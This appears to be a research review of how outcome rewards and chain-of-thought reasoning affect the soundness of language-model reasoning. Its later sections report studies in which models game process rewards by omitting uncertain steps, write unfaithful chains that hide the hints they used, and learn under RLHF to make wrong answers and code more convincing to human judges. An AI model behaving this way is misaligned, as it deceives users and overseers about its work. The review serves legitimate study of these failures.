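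Stronger models also produce lucky chains on some questions. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a set of 32 questions that a weaker model had answered correctly only by luck. The rates of lucky chains were 4 in 29 for GPT-5-thinking, 8 in 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 in 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 in 25 for o4-mini. The rates on ordinary mathematics are probably much lower, because the researchers chose these questions to provoke lucky chains.

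Training on chains that reach the right answer through bad reasoning reduced accuracy only slightly in one experiment. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50,000 of its own responses and varied the share of these lucky chains from 0% to 30%. Accuracy fell from 63.1% to 61.3% on one visual mathematics benchmark and from 78.6% to 77.0% on another, and barely changed on a test of high-resolution pictures. But the experiment used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, and it measured only final answers, so a model could have become much more prone to inventing details without any drop in measured accuracy.

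### Does the reasoning get better during training?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR improves reasoning or only helps a model reach right answers in fewer attempts. Much of the argument is about Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. According to Wen and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that RLVR models beat their base models on a single attempt, but that the base models did better when K was large. Yue and colleagues proposed that the base models already contained all the correct reasoning, and that training only made it easier to find.

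Wen and colleagues reply that many of the base model's late successes are lucky. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would solve about 64% of the questions at least once in 1,024 attempts. They therefore propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain are correct. If D of G attempts pass both tests, the measure is

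$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

The fraction is the chance that K attempts picked at random from the G include none of the D good ones. If 4 of 16 attempts have the right answer and only one of those has a sound chain of thought, Pass@4 is 73% and CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

Wen's team compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each chain of thought several times. The base model caught up on ordinary Pass@K, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to K = 1,024. The advantage was much less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model could already solve the problems within a few attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems.

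They also repeated the training and checked the model's chains of thought along the way. The share of correct answers that had correct reasoning rose slowly from the first steps onward. After 180 steps, the model got nearly all of the easier training questions right, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

Ding and colleagues saw no such improvement when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct answers that were lucky stayed near 30%. In the simple example with 40 sound chains, that share should fall as sound chains become more common. A constant share could mean that flawed chains were also reaching correct answers more often, or that the judge was marking chains as flawed because of features of the writing that training didn't change.

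Both results depend heavily on the judge. Wen and colleagues require a correct chain to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that skips steps can fail even if everything it writes is true. They checked some of the hardest cases by hand and repeated each judgement, but repetition doesn't remove a consistent bias. A judge can also miss many lucky chains. Lu and colleagues gave about 30,000 of them to a 32-billion-parameter model, which flagged 46% without help, 50% when given the final answer, and 82% when given a full worked solution.

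Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, may reconcile the two sides. Yang compared 20 released models with the reasoning models their developers had started reinforcement learning from. When the limit on response length was tight, 82% of the change in scores came from whether the model finished within it. An unfinished response gets no reward, however good its steps are, so finishing is one of the first things a model can learn from an outcome reward. When the starting model had enough room to finish, the trained model was right more often on problems that both could finish. Training rarely let models solve new problems, which added a net gain of at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four physics and mathematics sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up on resampling or reading.

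RLVR may well make a model choose sound chains of reasoning more often, as Wen and colleagues argue, while adding few that it could not already produce. That seems the most likely interpretation for mathematics.

### When the chain doesn't affect the answer

If a model can reach the answer without its chain of thought, sound and flawed chains will succeed equally often. Then α equals β in the formula above, both average advantages are zero, and the outcome reward does nothing to keep the chain sound. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) found that this happens often on some kinds of task.

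They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary instruction-following model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises whose answers a program can check. They measured two properties of the model's chains of thought before and after training.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) tests whether the chain affects the answer. The researchers cut the chain off after each token, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability of the answer it would have given after the full chain. If pₖ is that probability after k tokens and T is the length of the chain, then

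$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. A CIR near 0 means that the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to write, which is a form of unfaithful reasoning.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) tests whether a reader could get the answer from the chain. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and ask GPT-4o mini to work out the answer twice, once with the original question and once without. The chain scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer, and 0 otherwise.

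After training, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On one task, which asks for a series of operations on a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its chains of thought shrank to vague plans that left out the intermediate grids.

The researchers then trained the model to answer directly, without a chain. On the tasks that had ended with both CIR and SR below 0.15, direct answering was about 5 points more accurate than training with a chain. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, training with a chain was 18 points more accurate. The chains in the first group evidently didn't help the model answer correctly, so rewarding correct answers gave it no incentive to improve them.

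Two remedies raised both CIR and SR. The first, tested on eight of the worst tasks, was to fine-tune the model on example reasoning chains from o3-mini before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and less than 0.1 without examples, and accuracy also rose. The second was to add CIR or SR to the reward, which did not clearly reduce accuracy.

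This is good evidence against assuming that outcome rewards will produce useful chains, but weaker evidence about false statements, because neither measure tests whether a chain is true. The passage about the invented horse would probably get full marks for sufficiency, because anyone who read it would count four horses. Also, CIR and SR did not fall on more than half of the tasks, the main results come from one small model, and the eight worst tasks were puzzles and grid exercises outside ordinary mathematics.

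### Li and Ng's three theorems

Li and Ng base their theoretical case against outcome rewards on three theorems. Hu and colleagues repeat the main part of the argument in their survey to explain how such rewards increase hallucination, but the argument doesn't establish this mechanism.

Li and Ng claim in their theorem on variance that training updates become extremely noisy when correct answers are rare. For a model with probability p of being right, they derive a variance proportional to p(1 − p), which shrinks from 0.25 when p is 50% to about 0.01 when p is 1%. The noise relative to the average update, √((1 − p)/p), grows from 1 to about 10 over the same range. Li and Ng make this comparison in the proof, but the theorem is stated as a claim that the variance itself is high. Rare successes certainly make learning slow and erratic, but the formula gives no reason to expect false statements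 more than abstentions.

The theorem on entropy concerns how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Li and Ng argue that a model must keep trying many different outputs to find the rewarded ones, so its entropy has to stay high, which raises the risk of hallucination. This confuses what successful exploration needs with what the reward enforces, because a model that always writes the same correct response has zero entropy and still gets the highest possible reward.

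Li and Ng support this claim with an argument rather than measurements, and the evidence from training suggests the opposite. Yang's review of earlier work cites studies in which reinforcement learning narrowed the range of a model's outputs, and others in which minimising entropy reproduced much of the gain from reinforcement learning. The second result would be very surprising if RLVR needed high entropy. Ding and colleagues trained with "clip-higher", a technique from DAPO that developers use to stop entropy from collapsing, which would be unnecessary if the reward alone kept entropy high. These findings don't support a general rise in entropy, though it could still be high on particular questions.

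The theorem on local optima correctly states that a model certain of a wrong answer gets no signal to change, because GRPO makes no update when every attempt fails. This explains why an error can persist, but not how the model became certain of it. The theorem applies equally to a model that always answers a question with "I don't know", so it gives no reason to expect false answers instead. Real models are also rarely completely certain. If one attempt in a hundred is right, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success, and training can begin to correct the error.

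The entropy and local-optimum theorems also describe opposite problems. In the first, a model spreads its probability too widely, and in the second, it concentrates that probability on a single answer. Both could happen on different questions, but Li and Ng don't show how often either does.

### Rewarding the steps instead

If the problem is that one score covers every step, the obvious solution is a process reward, which scores each step separately. Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome rewards on math word problems in 2022. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reports that the study found training on outcomes alone required fewer labels but often produced "flaky" reasoning, while supervising the steps greatly reduced reasoning errors.

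Palandye and colleagues ran their own comparison, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of a chain's steps whose calculation matched one in the reference solution, with a penalty for chains that were too long.

| Reward | Accuracy, 1,319 questions | Logically valid chains, 45 questions | Steps matching the reference, 45 questions |
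|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 79% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |

Rewarding steps alone gave the highest accuracy but the fewest valid chains. GPT-4o, which classified the errors, often found contradictions in that model's chains, probably because the reward checked each calculation against the reference but not whether the steps agreed with one another. Adding a small outcome component seems to have helped, though a mixture of 90% outcome and 10% step reward did worst of all the trained versions, at 49.3%.

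According to the abstract, process rewards led to more valid steps and chain lengths closer to the reference, but the paper's own table shows fewer valid steps and chain lengths further from the reference. Oddly, the model trained only to match reference steps matched fewer of them than the untrained model did. Each result comes from a single training run, and with 45 questions, the difference between 22% and 40% is only eight chains. The accuracy gap may well be real, but the figures on reasoning quality are too weak to support a conclusion in either direction.

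Models can also exploit a process reward. Ding and colleagues rewarded a model for the proportion of correct steps before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was very confident about and to skip the uncertain ones. Accuracy improved at first and then stalled. Readers of such a chain would find no mistake because the uncertain steps were missing.

Using a trained model to score the steps doesn't necessarily help. In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted a model's chains by whether the reasoning and the final answer were right, with people checking the steps. Two step-scoring models gave chains that reached the right answer through bad reasoning about the same scores as fully correct ones. They also scored sound chains with a wrong final answer about as low as chains that got both wrong. The paper suggests that such models have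 this bias because developers usually train them on chains filtered by final answer. That explanation doesn't easily fit one of the two models, which is named after PRM800K, a set of step-by-step labels written by people.

Ding and colleagues had more success with a compromise. They kept an outcome reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but gave 0 to lucky chains, which they trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to detect. This rule still reinforces lucky chains while wrong answers outnumber sound ones, but discourages them once sound ones outnumber wrong ones. The model can therefore use lucky chains early in training and drop them later. In their experiments, the share of lucky chains fell substantially, and accuracy rose on two years of AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Training took less than 20% longer.

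## What does writing out steps do to a factual answer?

Writing out steps usually makes a model more likely to get a fact right. But a chain of thought can introduce a false statement that leads to a wrong answer, and it makes the remaining wrong answers look more certain. Letting a reasoning model think longer often makes it answer more questions, and many of the extra answers are wrong.

These effects occur when someone uses a finished model, so the best evidence compares the same model with its reasoning on and off, or with different prompts.

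### How a chain of thought helps a model remember

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helps models answer factual questions even when there is nothing to calculate, such as naming the tenth king of Nepal. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question. With reasoning on, every model produced a correct answer to more of the questions, and in some cases Qwen3-32B nearly doubled its score on SimpleQA.

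Writing out steps can improve a factual answer partly because recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach. When asked for the tenth king in a line, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong one without reasoning, but got it right when it reasoned and listed the kings in order. The researchers then took the facts from its reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning off. The model still answered correctly. When they used meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king.

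The other reason is that each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chains with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length:

| What came before the answer | SimpleQA, corrected version | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think", repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| A real chain of thought | 27.9% | 56.9% |

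On a single attempt, filler provided more than three quarters of the improvement. Over many attempts, filler never matched a real chain of thought, while a short list of recalled facts recovered most of the gain. On the SimpleQA questions, performance peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

Writing out steps could also help a model infer a fact it has never stored. For instance, it might infer where the band Oasis played early on by combining facts about Manchester and its music clubs. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates this explanation from easier recall by looking at which facts benefit. Easier recall should help only with stored facts, while inference should help whether or not the model has stored the fact. The paper concludes that easier recall is the main benefit.

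Reasoning models don't always use this ability fully. Ma and Hewitt found that four of them did better on factual questions when explicitly asked to think step by step, although they don't need such a prompt for mathematics questions. Training on mathematics apparently doesn't teach a model the best way to recall facts.

Writing out steps can help a lot in medicine, where questions often require several steps of reasoning as well as facts. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested 11 models on seven tasks and found that chain of thought significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to over 97%. The paper credits the model's ability to check itself, though better recall could also explain the improvement. Doctors who reviewed the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them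 to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge.

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) seems to contradict this. It reports medical hallucination rates of 68.7% for reasoning models and 64.7% for others, and attributes this partly to reasoning chains that carry early false premises forward. But it compares different models, so the first study is better evidence about the effect of writing out steps.

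### When an early statement is false

A model builds on its own mistakes as well as its correct steps. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration. When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no, then justified its answer by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). When asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly said no.

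"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested two models on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. GPT-4 answered 17% correctly and the older ChatGPT model 40%. When shown the false claims from their own explanations, GPT-4 recognized 87% as false and ChatGPT 67%. The models had made these claims to support answers they had already given, even though they had enough knowledge to reject most of them.

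In that experiment, over 95% of responses began with "yes" or "no" and gave the reasons afterwards, which is the reverse of a chain of thought. The results support writing the steps first. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", the models made no errors on the senator questions and got at most 10% of the prime number questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong.

An error in one written step can also cause errors in later steps. In one flight problem, ChatGPT listed three flights from city E when there were only two, and in the next step it chose the flight that didn't exist. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures contained an error that followed from an earlier one in this way.

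Gekhman and colleagues looked for the same problem in a modern reasoning model. They extracted the facts from Gemini 2.5 Flash's chains, checked each one with a web search, and compared chains whose facts were all true with chains that contained at least one false fact:

| Questions | Correct answers, all facts true | Correct answers, at least one false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, corrected version | 41.4% | 26.4% |
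| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Much of this gap may come from the questions themselves. A model that knows little about a person will tend to get both the background and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore also compared chains for the same question, plotting the success rate of chains with false facts against that of clean chains. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 on one test and 0.86 on the other, where 1 would suggest no effect. This is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because some of the success rates came from only ten chains, and random error in the clean chains' rates would flatten the line even if false facts had no effect.

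Another of their experiments gives a better idea of how much harm false facts do. Among chains that recalled any facts, keeping only those whose facts were all true raised accuracy from 30.2% to 31.3% on SimpleQA and from 58.4% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. So false facts probably do some harm, but their effect over a whole test is much smaller than the gaps in the table.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured snowballing in long answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It calculated the ratio of how often a claim was unsupported after an unsupported claim to how often it was unsupported after a supported one. This ratio rose from 1.28 to 2.85 as the models got larger. In responses that contained both kinds of claim, which shows the model knew something about the topic, the ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.71.

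A ratio of 1.71 would turn a 10% chance of an unsupported claim into 17%. That doesn't mean larger models make more false claims overall. Some of the clustering may also have causes other than snowballing. A model may know a lot about a scientist's research and nothing about the scientist's childhood, so false claims will appear together in the childhood paragraph even if none causes the next.

### Why errors don't simply multiply

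Suppose a chain has ten steps, each step is right 95% of the time, and the answer is right only if every step is. The chance of a correct answer is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 100 steps, it falls to about 0.6%. Reasoning models often write very long chains and still solve hard problems, so this calculation must leave something out.

Multiplying the accuracy of each step to estimate the accuracy of a whole chain assumes that every step matters, errors are independent, and the model never corrects itself. Correction makes the largest difference. If each step is 95% reliable and the model corrects four out of five errors before they affect the answer, each step is in effect 99% reliable. A ten-step chain then succeeds 90% of the time and a 100-step chain 37% of the time.

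If errors cluster, the number of chains that contain an error changes very little. Suppose steps are still right 95% of the time on average, but an error is 1.71 times as likely after another error as after a correct step. Then about 61% of ten-step chains contain no error. Slightly fewer chains contain an error than if errors were independent, but those that do contain more of them.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested correction directly. They collected chains from nine open reasoning models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models had solved. They cut each chain at one of five points, inserted a disruption such as a wrong step or a made-up mathematical fact, and had the same model finish the chain eight times. A model counted as having recovered if at least five of the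 eight attempts reached the right answer.

Most models recovered nearly every time. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. When the researchers inserted five wrong steps into one chain, with some of the model's own reasoning between them, the two strongest models still recovered more than 99% of the time. Recovery depended mainly on the model that finished the chain. QwQ-32B succeeded on 97% of problems when it took over chains from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while the smaller model succeeded on only 67% when it took over from QwQ-32B.

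The models often recovered by expressing doubt. In one problem, the model had to find a two-digit number that, with a 5 put in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times its original value. The inserted false statement was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. In chains with no insertion, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. That share jumped after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences.

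Paraphrasing a model's chain of thought reduced accuracy more consistently than inserting errors did. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the first part of a chain while keeping its content, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 7%. The reasoning models then continued in the same confident style and were less accurate. Paraphrasing near the start also shortened most models' chains by about 60%.

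These results probably overstate how well models recover from their own factual errors. The models could already solve the problems, and another model wrote the errors, which may have made them easier to notice. Some of the "errors" may not have been wrong, since the paper's example of a wrong step for the two-digit problem correctly restates the problem. Most importantly, a model can check a false mathematical statement against the problem or by calculating, but it can check a wrong birthday it has written down only against its memory.

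Recovery can also mean that the answer never depended on the damaged step. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments from 2023 in which Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning chains short or added errors to them, and models could still reach the right answer. Von Recum and colleagues found visible corrections, which are evidence that models do repair the damage in at least some cases.

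Checking can also introduce errors. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, studied a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. They scored each step by how much the model's predicted next token changed across its later layers. In some faulty chains, a correct step was followed by one that had an extremely high score and introduced an error, a pattern they call "spurious verification". They also found that late steps in faulty chains attended more to earlier steps with unusual scores. They interpret this as the model returning to its mistakes, but a step with an unusual score is not necessarily wrong.

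### Going in circles and ignoring the chain

Yao and colleagues identified two other ways in which a chain can fail on a factual question. In "flaw repetition", as in DeepMath-Zero's endless quotation, the model keeps rewording the same flawed idea. In "think-answer mismatch", the final answer differs from the one the chain reached. The table gives the share of wrong outputs with each problem, as judged by Qwen3-32B:

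| Model | Training | Repetition, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 5.6% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 17.8% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation alone | 9.7% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

In one mismatch, the model was asked who founded the jazz band the Red Hot Peppers. It settled on Freddie Keppard in its chain, with some doubt, and then confidently named Fred Hager in its answer. (Yao and colleagues list Keppard as correct, but the founder was Jelly Roll Morton.)

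Neither behaviour appeared in the two non-reasoning models tested. Even for DeepMath-Zero, about four in five wrong outputs showed neither, so most factual errors have another cause. With only one model for each kind of training, the differences could also come from size or from the underlying model. GLM-4-Z1-32B is more than four times as large as the other two.

They also measured calibration on TriviaQA by asking each question ten times and treating the share of attempts that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. The expected calibration error fell from 0.146 for the non-reasoning counterpart of GLM-4-Z1-32B to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B itself. It rose by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero, 0.073 for Qwen3-14B and 0.015 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. For these three models, confidence therefore became a less reliable guide to accuracy, though the change for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is small.

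The same paper reports that a probe, a small program trained on a model's internal activity, became less accurate at predicting whether some reasoning models would answer correctly. Nine of the ten probe accuracies it gives are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which suggests a mix-up in the table. The claim that these models lose their internal signal of uncertainty therefore needs better evidence.

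### Does thinking for longer help?

Turning reasoning on helps recall, but adding more usually doesn't. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how long 14 reasoning models reasoned about questions from SimpleQA and two other factual benchmarks. They used effort settings where a model had them, and for some open models they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. They told most models to answer only when sure.

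Accuracy hardly changed for most models when they reasoned for longer. o4-mini used over eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy was about the same. Gemini 2.5 improved at first as its reasoning budget grew, because the smallest budgets often cut its reasoning off.

The error rate often rose. On SimpleQA, more thinking had these effects:

| Model | Change in error rate, in points |
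|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 |

Longer thinking mostly changed how often the models answered, without adding much knowledge. gpt-oss-20b answered more often, and 95% of its new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had declined at lower effort. Grok-3 mini answered less often, and 93% of the errors it no longer made were on questions it now declined.

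Gemini 4 Carbon guessed more often at high effort, which suggests that newer models can show the same pattern. The effect is usually smaller when the model is deciding whether to use a tool, as in the tests that switched Qwen3's reasoning on and off.

Zhao and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for an existing belief. In one example, gpt-oss-20b suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". At low effort, it stopped without giving an answer. At high effort, it continued reasoning, mentioned a CV and a website it could not open, and ended up "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong.

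They also found that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17% at high effort. They describe this as appearing earlier, but the high-effort chains were over eight times as long, so the answer probably appeared about three times as many tokens into the chain. A larger share of the chain followed the wrong answer at high effort, but the figures don't show that this text made the model more confident.

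The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that longer thinking can't create new information about a fact that follows no pattern, such as a birthday, so its benefit should be limited. This is compatible with the benefit that Gekhman and colleagues found, because some thinking can help a model retrieve a stored birthday that it might miss if it answered immediately. Once the model has retrieved what it can, further thinking adds little.

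### How a chain hides doubt

The probability a model gives its answer can help a reader detect errors. If a model gives "1931" a probability of 55% and "1932" 40%, a reader has reason to doubt "1931". A chain of thought can remove this warning because it often names an answer before the model gives its final one. The final answer can then get a high probability because it repeats what the chain already said.

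If q is the question, c a possible chain and a an answer, then the model's overall probability of giving that answer is

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_c P(c \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, c)$$

Suppose that 60% of a model's chains of thought settle on 1931 and 40% on 1932, and that the model then gives the chosen year with a probability of 99%. A single response will show 99% confidence, whichever year it contains. The model's real uncertainty is still about 60 to 40, but it shows only when someone asks the question several times.

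Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, measured this on multiple-choice questions. The table shows results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B with and without a chain of thought. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over several options. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 50% the probability would be useless for spotting wrong answers.

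| Test | Accuracy | Entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 67.4% → 87.9% | 67.7 → 4.9 | 78.2% → 70.2% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 59.3% → 72.4% | 82.6 → 5.5 | 73.1% → 68.3% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 54.6% → 77.4% | 80.7 → 10.6 | 71.8% → 64.2% |

On MMLU, chain-of-thought reasoning roughly halved wrong answers, from 45 to 23 in every 100, but made the remaining ones harder to spot. Some increase in confidence was justified, since the model was right more often. But on ARC-Challenge, wrong answers tended to have low probabilities without a chain of thought, whereas with one their probabilities were about as high as those of answers in general. The fall in AUROC may be partly a selection effect, if the chain of thought mainly corrected the errors that were easiest to detect.

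Cheng and colleagues then tested eight ways of detecting hallucinations across different models, prompts, datasets and grading methods. Detection got worse with chains of thought in 440 of 768 combinations, or 57%. About half would get worse if chains made no difference, so the overall effect is modest. Perplexity, which uses the probabilities of the tokens in a response, got worse in 64 of 96 combinations. EigenScore, which compares several responses to the same question, got worse in 48 of 96.

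This fits the equation, because comparing several responses reveals disagreement between chains. The paper also claims, too broadly, that methods based on a model's internal state degrade more than consistency checks do. One internal-state method, based on attention, got worse in only 41 of 96 cases.

Asking the model how certain it is can fail too. When a model gave a wrong answer about Walter Matthau's first film, a prompt asking for steps led it to add that the answer was based on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Three of 15 sampled responses named the right film, *The Kentuckian*. Asking the same question several times can therefore reveal uncertainty that a single response doesn't show, but it won't help when a model makes the same mistake every time.

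### Chains that leave out the real reason

Turpin and colleagues demonstrated unfaithful reasoning in 2023. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, models picked answers because of superficial cues in the prompt and then rationalized them with a chain of thought.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied the same idea to reasoning models by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

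The researchers also tested whether outcome rewards make chains more faithful. They expected that hard problems would force a model to rely on its chain, which would then reveal more of what influenced its answer. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming tasks. Faithfulness at first rose in relative terms, by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA's science questions, but it levelled off at 28% and 20%, so most chains still didn't mention the hints. The ReasoningGym experiments showed that whether an outcome reward encourages a model to use its chain depends on the task.

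In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought. Instead, they often invented reasons why the wrong answer was right. In Anthropic's illustration, a model given a hint that fish increases cancer risk writes a long medical argument for that claim. The experiment shows that a model can learn to defend a false answer without being rewarded for the defence, though not how often ordinary training has this effect, since the researchers deliberately rewarded wrong answers.

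Anthropic notes that its questions were easy enough to answer without a chain of thought, and that a model might have to reveal more when a task requires one. Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looked for inconsistencies on ordinary questions. If a model says yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and also says yes when asked whether B is longer than A, its argument for at least one answer must be faulty. The paper found unfaithful chains even though the questions contained no hints. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

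*Lie to Me* (2026) also cites a test in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were all much more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. The test used only hints in which the user suggested an answer. Reasoning training may therefore make chains of thought more faithful than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting does, while leaving them far from complete.

The exact percentages are uncertain because later attempts to repeat Anthropic's test did not reproduce R1's figures, and the score depends heavily on which model judges the chains. Newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models still change their answers to match hints, but less often when the hint is wrong. The GPT-5.6 models follow wrong hints relatively often and rarely mention them. For many of these newer models, outsiders can see only a summary of the chain, so a hint missing from the summary could still appear in the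 full chain.

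## Do human and AI judges reward reasoning that only sounds right?

Human and AI judges often reward reasoning that only sounds right, especially when they have little time, can't see the evidence or know less than the model they are judging. Such judges accept some wrong answers because the answers read well, and training a model on their verdicts can make convincing wrong answers more common. How much this happens in released models is uncertain, because the best-known experiment has serious flaws and most of the others used small models.

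### What a judge's approval pays for

Business plans and shopping advice have no answer key, so a program can't check them the way it can check a sum or run code. For such tasks, developers use scores from people, reward models or language models told to act as judges.

Let c be the share of responses that are right, h the share of right responses that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong responses that it accepts. The average reward is then

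$$\text{approval} = c\,h + (1-c)\,f$$

An ideal answer checker accepts every right answer (h = 1) and no wrong ones (f = 0), so a model can raise its reward only by being right more often, however well it writes. With a fallible judge, the model can also raise its reward by making wrong answers more convincing, which increases f. When it can't find the right answer, this is the only way. Suppose half the responses are right and the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an approval rate of 60%. If more convincing writing leads the judge to accept 70% of the wrong ones, approval rises to 75% with no gain in accuracy. To reach 75% through accuracy alone, the model would have to get 87.5% of its answers right.

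### Wrong answers that pass inspection

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training has this effect on real people. (This is a different Wen from the one whose team proved the theorem about sound chains.) The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models. One read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

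For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses. For programming, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

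Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The table compares their verdicts on outputs from before and after training:

| Setting | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
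| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

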